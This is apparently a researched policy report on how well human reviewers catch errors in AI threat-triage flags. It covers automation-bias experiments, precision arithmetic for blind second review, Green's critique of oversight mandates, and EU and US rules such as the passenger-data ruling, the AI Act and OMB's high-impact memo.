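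Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known test in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient contained the most carbohydrate and what should replace it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

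| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing undid a little under half of the damage from wrong advice and did not reduce the benefit of having the AI. People still did much better without the AI on the questions where its advice was wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first is better than a short wait.

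Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system most also tended to do worst when it was wrong. An agency that chooses its software based on analysts' preferences may therefore choose the version that misleads them most.

The benefit also depended on the person. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly on the full task, which included choosing a replacement. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a similar pattern among 1,000 Chinese students using ChatGPT, whose general willingness to think mattered more than their wish to check a particular claim.

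In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, a task much closer to threat triage. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into their decisions. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse. Unlike a photograph of a meal, a patient's notes or an angry message may not contain most of the evidence needed to correct the AI, so thinking about them for longer may not help.

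Answering first can also create false confidence. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. If an analyst suspects Omar after reading a bad translation, and the model reaches the same conclusion from the same translation, the analyst may become more confident without any new evidence.

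Recording each analyst's first answer is useful even if it doesn't improve decisions, because the agency can see how much the model changed that answer. An analyst who nearly always ends up at the model's score is exercising very little judgement.

The main drawback of judging the original first is that it loses some of the staff time that ICE introduced its summaries to save. The analyst will also know that everything in the queue was flagged. That matters little if they understand that fewer than 1% of flags are correct, but the summary and the reasons can be much more persuasive, so the agency most needs to hide those.

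### Telling analysts how often flags are wrong

The screen could tell analysts that about one in 112 similar flags has been correct, instead of showing "90% confident". In the first of three experiments in a medical setting, Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told people what percentage of an AI's recommendations were wrong. Emphasising the risk of error protected their decisions better than emphasising accuracy, even though "90% accurate" and "10% wrong" mean the same thing.

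The wording of a flag also affects an analyst's judgement. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Some of the advice came from a model biased towards sending the police to African American and Muslim people. According to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, some participants received an instruction, such as to call the police, while others saw only a flag for a risk of violence. The biased instructions influenced people strongly, and the flags influenced them less. A triage system should therefore mark the worrying passage without recommending that the analyst refer the sender.

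An agency has to measure the precision of its flags, meaning the share that are correct, before it can display that figure to analysts. It needs separate figures for explicit bomb threats and angry language, because an average can hide large differences. Analysts who see that only one flag in 112 is correct may stop reading carefully, so the screen should include a reminder that a second reading is worthwhile even at much lower odds.

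### Source text and explanations

Keeping the original text or recording beside every summary lets analysts check the model's work, and they are more likely to do so if checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes people as weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. On this view, a forcing design works by changing how much effort thinking takes.

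If the claim "the speaker mentions a weapon" links to the few seconds of Omar's call that it is based on, and shows the Arabic word with its possible meanings, an Arabic speaker can find the mistake almost immediately. With a link to the whole call, the analyst would have to search for the evidence. The agency has to pay linguists to check flags for analysts who don't know Arabic, but it could limit the cost by having them check only the flags that are about to lead to action.

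An explanation without this kind of evidence can lead people to trust an AI too much. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. *Who Does What?* cites similar research in which language models' explanations led users to overestimate how accurate the answers were.

"Black Box Warfare" tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to its abstract, which is reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They tended to reject the AI's advice, especially when a strike would harm many civilians, but explanations made them less reluctant to follow it. That is an improvement if the advice is right, but it puts civilians at greater risk if the advice is wrong. An agency therefore has to test explanations on correct and false flags separately,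 since an overall rise in acceptance could mean better or worse decisions.

### The strongest innocent explanation

A review could require the analyst to write down the most convincing harmless reading of the message before upholding a flag. For Omar's call, that reading might be that he is joking about paying a caterer. The analyst could then check, for example, whether he laughs and what the rest of the call is about.

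The idea has good theoretical support. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that existing forcing designs still inform people only about the option the machine recommends, and that tools should also help them weigh the alternatives. A triage screen built this way would list the evidence for an attack and the evidence for a wedding side by side.

There is less experimental support. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes research in which making people consider why an AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance. This seems to be the meal experiment, but none of its three designs included that question.

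The most relevant experiment had 156 participants and compared three methods with a control group, using tasks based on intercepted signals, imagery and open sources. The methods were challenging a conclusion through adversarial questioning, generating alternative scenarios, and using aids for reasoning about probability. Adversarial questioning worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group. It helped most when the evidence was ambiguous, as evidence about threats usually is.

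The experiment comes from a doctoral dissertation and had only about 39 people per method. The improvement was 1.3 standard deviations, which is surprisingly large for such a simple change, so another team should repeat the experiment before an agency relies on the result. A rise in overall accuracy also doesn't show whether people upheld fewer false flags or missed fewer threats.

Someone can invent an innocent explanation for almost anything, including Zachary Newell's posts about a preschool. An explanation should count only if it fits the details and the analyst has checked it. Analysts who dismiss a flag could also have to state what would have made them uphold it. Writing an innocent explanation for each of the 10,089 flags would take about 504 hours at three minutes each, so it makes more sense to require one only when an analyst intends to uphold the flag.

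### A second reviewer who does not know the first decision

Suppose each reviewer upholds 80% of correct flags and 5% of false ones. The first reviewer passes on 72 real threats and about 500 harmless messages, a precision of 13%. A second reviewer then judges those 572 without knowing that anyone has upheld them. If their mistakes are independent, the result is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{72 \times 0.8}{72 \times 0.8 + 500 \times 0.05} = \frac{57.6}{82.6} \approx 70\%$$

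At five minutes per item, the second review takes about 48 hours, compared with 841 for the first, but the second reviewer wrongly dismisses another 14 real threats. If the second reviewer knows the first decision and follows it, precision stays at 13%.

An agency can also act when either reviewer upholds a flag. If both read everything, they would catch 86 of the 90 threats but also uphold about 975 false flags. That rule suits a decision to look further, but a decision to send the police is better made only when both reviewers agree.

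Real reviewers will do worse than this, because they share training, language and prejudices. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports mixed evidence on whether a second person helps with missed targets, and notes that the practice may be too expensive. The agency also has to give the second reviewer a mix of upheld and dismissed flags, so that they can't guess the first decision. A language model used as the second reviewer needs the same precautions, since Liu and Gao found that instructions did not reliably stop models from deferring to a tool.

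### Unflagged messages, time limits and queues

None of these designs finds the ten threats that the model never flagged. A random audit of 1,000 unflagged messages would probably miss them too, since it would have only about a 1% chance of including one. If the audit found no threats, that would show only that there were probably fewer than 3,000 threats in the whole pile.

Audits work better if staff concentrate on messages just below the threshold, or on languages and dialects where the model has performed badly. The agency can also plant test threats before transcription and translation, and count how many reach an analyst. If 90% of the English threats reach an analyst but only 40% of the Somali ones do, the agency has found a weakness that even a careful final reviewer could not detect.

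A minimum reading time is easy to impose but may achieve little, because an analyst can look away until the countdown ends. In visual searches, making people wait before they could respond did not eliminate the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second wait was different because it came before the AI's suggestion appeared, so people had a reason to think about the answer themselves.

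Capping the number of flags in the queue gives analysts more time without dictating how they use it. Flags above the cap go unread, and some will be real threats. But without a cap, hurried analysts miss threats too, and managers can tell themselves that somebody checked every flag. A cap makes managers decide openly whether to hire more staff, raise the threshold for flagging or accept the risk.

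### Stronger evidence for graver action

The cost rule gives a different probability threshold for each action, but a busy analyst can't calculate a probability for every message. An agency could turn the thresholds into fixed requirements.

| Proposed action | What the agency could require |
|---|---|
| Read the conversation | A flag |
| Look up earlier reports | One analyst upholds the flag after reading the original |
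| Refer the person to the police | Two reviewers agree independently, and a linguist has checked any translation |
| Arrest or detain | New evidence from outside the flagged text |

The last step should use evidence that could prove the flag wrong. In the ChatGPT case, the Florida woman's screenshots could have done that, but not a second summary of the same conversation. Waiting for such evidence causes delay, so the agency needs an emergency route for messages that describe an attack in the next hour. It should afterwards check how often staff used that route for cases that were not emergencies.

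### Green's objection to human oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks that governments expect far too much from human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, so they do not reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. He also argues that promising human oversight makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

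One of Green's examples is facial recognition in London, where police overestimated the credibility of the software's matches about threefold. He also warns against judging oversight by how often people override the algorithm, because they may be overriding correct advice. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his comment to the Financial Times that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

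Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. For threat triage, the agency would have to report how many planted false flags its analysts upheld, because saying that an analyst reviews every flag would no longer be enough.

People don't always defer to the AI. Forcing designs reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment, and Bono's analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the AI had marked safe. This evidence weakens the first step of Green's argument without refuting it. The designs that worked in one experiment failed in the psychiatric one, which is a good reason to demand evidence for each use.

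A better reply is that a weak check can be preferable to none. If reviewers reject only a tenth of false flags, they still spare about 1,000 people in the running example. Whether this answers Green depends on what the agency would have done without reviewers. If it would have used the model anyway, the reviewers do some good. But if officials approved the model because they were promised review, the programme exposes about 9,000 people who would otherwise have been left alone.

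Green's own proposal is difficult to apply to an intelligence agency, which can't hold a full public debate about how it detects attackers. The agency could still publish its reviewers' error rates, which would be of little use to a terrorist, and show the details to an independent body with security clearance. Public approval also doesn't guarantee a good decision, since a frightened public may approve a system that mostly harms a minority.

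Later writers share many of Green's concerns. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI and argues that it needs much closer scrutiny. Ruschemeier and Hondrich, in *Automation bias in public administration*, argue that the usual distinction between "fully automated" and "human" decisions is untenable. An approval that takes 20 seconds is formally a human decision, though in practice it is very close to a fully automated one.

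### When to narrow or stop the screening

Better review cannot rescue every system. An agency should compare the harm its screening prevents with the harm it causes, counting only threats that it would not have discovered in another way. Let $T$ be the number of such threats it acts on, $F$ the number of harmless people it acts against, and $R$ the cost of reading and self-censorship. With $C_{FN}$ and $C_{FP}$ as the costs of a missed threat and of acting on a harmless message, as before, screening is worthwhile if

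$$T \times C_{FN} > F \times C_{FP} + R$$

The earlier example set the cost of a missed threat at 40,000 and of a wrongful arrest at 10,000. If reviewers uphold 30% of flags and police arrest everyone concerned, the benefit is at most 90 × 40,000, or 3.6 million, while the wrongful arrests cost about 29 million. The agency should stop making arrests on that basis. With two blind reviewers, about 58 real threats and 25 harmless people remain. The benefit is then about 2.3 million and the wrongful arrests cost 250,000, so the screening looks worthwhile.

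But suppose relatives, teachers or other users would have reported nine in ten of those threats in time. The benefit due to the screening then falls to about 230,000, less than the cost of the wrongful arrests. An agency that counts every threat it finds as a success will never notice this. The objection from rights still applies even when the benefit exceeds the cost.

Narrowing the model's use is often better than ending it. If reviewers fail the planted tests in one language, the agency can suspend screening in that language until it has enough linguists. If flags for angry language almost never lead to anything, it can drop that category and keep flagging explicit threats. It can also stop using the model on private conversations but keep using it to order a queue of public tips.

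Agencies should stop using a model to flag threats if no later check could separate real threats from false ones, as the National Research Council found with the polygraph, if the people who act on the flags won't wait for a check, or if commanders set an arrest quota that reviewers have to fill. In these cases, another reviewer would mostly just approve the flags.

Before starting a programme, an agency should decide which test results would make it stop. The decision becomes much harder once the programme is running, because whoever ends it risks being blamed for the next attack.

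## What do laws and agency rules require of the human reviewer?

In June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a screening system in which at least five out of six people flagged were false matches. The court let the system continue, largely because a person has to review every match. Few other rules require as much. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some police systems, but only from December 2027. US agencies have widely used an exemption from their government's rules, and the international declarations on military AI are not binding.

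### The ruling on airline passengers

The case is known as *Ligue des droits humains*, after the Belgian human rights group that brought it. Airlines must send their booking records for flights into and out of the EU to a government office called a Passenger Information Unit. To find people involved in terrorism or serious crime, software there compares each record with databases of wanted people and with criteria the unit set in advance, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would normally choose.

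The court took its figure from a review by the European Commission (2020). The last row below follows from the other two.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers the software flagged | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers passed on to the authorities after human review | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Share of flags that reviewers rejected | 84% | 81% |

"At least five out of six" is 83%, so it fits 2018 but slightly overstates 2019.

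These small percentages measure how few passengers the system affects, not how often its flags are right, although the Commission argued that they showed the system was well targeted. The EU's data protection board, the EDPB (2021), applied the 2019 rates to 924 million passengers, a rough count for 2018. At that scale, the software would flag about 5.5 million people a year, and reviewers would clear 4.4 million and pass on about a million.

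A flag can still be wrong after it passes review. Half of that million would be correct only if about 500,000 people involved in terrorism or serious crime flew each year, and the percentages can't show whether that many do.

Many of the false matches occur because two people have similar names and the booking gives no date of birth. The EDPB warned that the missing birth dates also make checking harder, since reviewers may be unable to tell the two people apart. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports that German software produced 111,588 matches in 2019, of which 1,960 remained after checking, or about one in 57. Some of the rejected matches were duplicates, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the EU figures, which count people.

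### Why the court accepted so many false matches

The judges called the number of false positives "fairly substantial" and accepted that it limits how well the system works. They still considered the system suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime because the Commission's review showed it had already identified passengers who posed a risk. They added that its suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly.

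The EDPB had found the same review much less convincing. The evidence of success was mainly thirteen case studies, without enough detail to assess them. In one, police arrested a fugitive as soon as he landed. Border officers would have checked him against the list of wanted people anyway, so the flag gave the police more time to prepare but may not have been necessary to catch him.

Review on this scale is at least feasible. At five minutes each, 5.5 million flags would take about 450,000 hours a year, or roughly 230 full-time staff across the EU.

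The court also set out what the reviewers must do:

- They have to examine every match individually, using objective criteria that their unit has laid down.
- They may pass a match on only if they find grounds for a reasonable suspicion.
- They have to hold back a result if they have reason to believe that the processing was discriminatory.
- Their unit has to keep records of the review, so that others can check whether it was lawful.

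The authorities who receive a match must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. These duties make rejection the default, since a reviewer who finds nothing suspicious must stop the case. According to Abraham's sources, the officers who checked Lavender's targets instead approved names by default, unless they noticed that a name belonged to a woman.

The court also requires that the criteria account for circumstances that point to innocence and that the units regularly revise the criteria to reduce false positives. But it sets no limit on the share of false matches and does not require anyone to test the reviewers. A unit could follow every procedure and still not know how often its staff refer harmless people for further action.

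### The ban on self-learning criteria

The directive behind the system requires "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that this rules out machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It also reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program flagged someone, human review may become pointless, and the person flagged may be unable to challenge the result in court.

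Lawyers disagree about how much this prohibits. A 2023 post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, called the passage "rather ambiguous" and interpreted it as allowing machine learning only under very strict conditions.

The ruling is about passenger data, not language models, but its reasoning can be applied to them. A language model does not usually change itself while an agency is using it, so it might pass a test that covered only whether the software rewrites its own criteria. The concern about understanding is harder to address, because the explanation a model generates for a flag may not describe how it produced that flag. A reviewer could check the flag by comparing the explanation with the original message, but this would not check the model itself.

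### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The system must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

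Telling people about a machine's errors helped in one of the experiments described earlier, but awareness is a modest goal because an agency can meet it with a training slide and still give its analysts 57 seconds for each flag. The agency sets the workload, even though the developer designs the screen. Article 26 requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which could be taken to include enough time, but it does not set a minimum.

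Article 14 has a stronger rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule doesn't apply to flags on text, even though a wrong flag on a message can do as much harm as a wrong match. It also has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, the settings where a wrong match is most likely to lead to detention. EU or national law can waive the second check there as disproportionate.

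Whether a triage tool counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. The high-risk systems listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* include those that sort emergency calls, assess the risk posed by people crossing a border, or profile people during criminal investigations. In May, the European Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to clarify which systems qualify, and its website gives examples.

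| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Monitors online posts and flags users for possible extremist links | Yes |
| Ranks emergency calls to the police by urgency | Yes |
| Alerts a call-taker to urgent calls, but leaves the decision to that person | Yes |
| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | No |
| Predicts where burglaries will happen, without naming anyone | No |

The first and last rows come from the European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, and the others from the Commission's examples for essential services. The third row matters most for triage, because a human decision at the end does not exempt the software. The fourth row leaves a gap, because transcription software would not need human oversight under Article 14 even if its errors made a harmless call look like a threat.

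Article 2 of the Act, which ETO reproduces in its archive of AI laws, also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and preserves the member states' powers over national security. So if a police force and an intelligence agency used the same model on the same kind of message, only the police would have to follow Article 14.

Even the police don't have to follow the EU's rules for high-risk AI yet. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include most triage software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products.

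### High-impact AI in the United States

A 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to apply extra safeguards when an AI system is "high-impact", meaning that its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal. An independent reviewer must also examine the impact assessment, but can work for the same agency.

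The memo presumes that many law enforcement uses are high-impact, but agency officials can decide that a particular use is not. FedScoop reported that in the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory, 51 active uses were high-impact and another 46 had been presumed high-impact until officials decided otherwise.

One of the 46 is ELITE, the tool that finds addresses for immigration officers. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (2025) justifies the exemption partly by saying that officers "review and validate" the output before they act. The department thus treats human review as a reason to require fewer safeguards, whereas the European court treated it as a duty that makes an unreliable system acceptable. The exemption also removes the requirement for tests and monitoring that might show whether the officers' review works.

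The department has a reasonable argument that not every police tool needs an impact assessment. Copying an address out of a court record is a narrow task, and the EU also exempts some narrow tasks. But under the AI Act, a system that profiles people cannot use that exemption. The American test is also a poor fit for triage. A score that determines which tips an analyst reads first can determine whether anyone reads a tip in time, but it is almost never the principal basis for an arrest, because someone always reads the tip before any arrest is made.

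ICE's tip-line tool, which summarises tips and suggests a category for each, is not among the 46. The Department of Homeland Security lists it as "not high-impact" without giving a reason, although it files the tool under law enforcement. In the EU's examples, software that alerts staff to urgent emergency calls is high-risk even if a person makes the decision. European regulators might not treat ICE's tool the same way, because a tip line is not quite an emergency line, but they would at least have to consider how the tool affects the order in which tips are reviewed.

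A system can be labelled high-impact and still lack the safeguards. ICE began using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints, in May 2025. The January inventory labelled it high-impact, but ICE had not finished its impact assessment or set up a fail-safe or an appeal process. Under the memo, agencies had to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the minimum requirements by 3 April 2026.

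In January, the FBI was using nine high-impact systems and had not completed any of the required risk management steps for them, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, missed the April deadline and had not published an updated inventory by August. The FBI may have completed some of the steps since January, but the public could not tell. FedScoop did not report that the FBI had stopped using any of the nine systems, or say whether the tip line's score was one of them.

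Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, said that an AI review board tests each use in various environments and that some are sent back because they are "just not ready", which suggests the bureau rejects some systems. Noyes also said the bureau had approved 139 uses, but the January inventory listed 50, so outsiders could not name most of the systems whose safeguards they might want to check.

These rules do not cover AI that is part of a national security system. The Biden administration issued a separate framework for such systems in October 2024. It banned some uses and set minimum safeguards for others. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies, so the framework may no longer reflect what agencies must do.

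The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, an older rule on intelligence analysis, also required analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. An analyst who followed these requirements for the report on Sami would probably discover that it rested on one translated call. But the directive governs finished analysis, and an analyst who closes or forwards hundreds of flags a day does not write an assessment of each.

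### Declarations on military AI

International texts on military AI explicitly mention automation bias. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy had the support of nearly 60 countries by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and be less prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues report that a draft text on autonomous weapons from UN talks in May 2025 called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" this bias.

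The UN wording is more demanding, because an army can detect automation bias only by measuring how often its staff accept wrong output. Training is easier to provide, but the evidence for it is thin. Knowledge of AI did not explain why West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. Such texts also focus more on automation bias than on algorithm aversion, according to Kahn and colleagues, who see algorithm aversion as the failure in the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655.

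Neither text binds anyone, and the UN talks have not produced a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

### Four tests of the rules

| | Measured error rates | Power to reject a flag | Redress for the person flagged | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU passenger-data ruling | Units must try to reduce false positives; no limit | Yes, and rejection is the default | A court can examine all the evidence | Yes, by the national data protection authority |
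| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Developers must state the software's accuracy | Yes | A complaint, and usually an explanation | Yes, by a national regulator |
| US high-impact rules | Agencies must test the software | Yes, through human oversight | An appeal | No, the reviewer can be internal |
| Political Declaration | Testing, but no stated error rate | Only a general ability to switch systems off | None | None |

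None of these rules requires an agency to measure how often its reviewers uphold false flags. Any provisions on accuracy concern the software. Even if a developer truthfully stated that its model wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, the agency would still not know how often its analysts catch those mistakes. The agency could measure this with planted test cases, and a regulator could require such tests without making the results public.

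The passenger-data ruling gives reviewers the clearest power to reject a flag, because it specifies when they must use it. The AI Act lets an overseer disregard the software's output but does not specify when they should, so that permission may be of little use to an analyst whose manager counts only missed threats.

Redress is useful only to people who know that software flagged them. The Court of Justice of the European Union required the authorities to explain how the criteria work in enough detail for a person to decide whether to sue, although they need not reveal the criteria themselves before the person sues. If the case reaches court, the judge and the person flagged must both be able to see all the evidence, including the criteria, unless showing it to the person would put state security at risk. American travellers who are repeatedly searched have no comparable right to find out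 whether they are on a watchlist.

Outside inspection depends on who does the screening. The AI Act's law enforcement category covers police forces and those acting on their behalf, so it probably would not cover a company that screens its users' chats on its own initiative and reports some of them. If a European police force arrested Sami because of the mistranslated call, the Act would usually entitle him, from December 2027, to an explanation of the software's part in the decision. It would not entitle him to one if an intelligence agency had made the same mistake while using the software only for national security.
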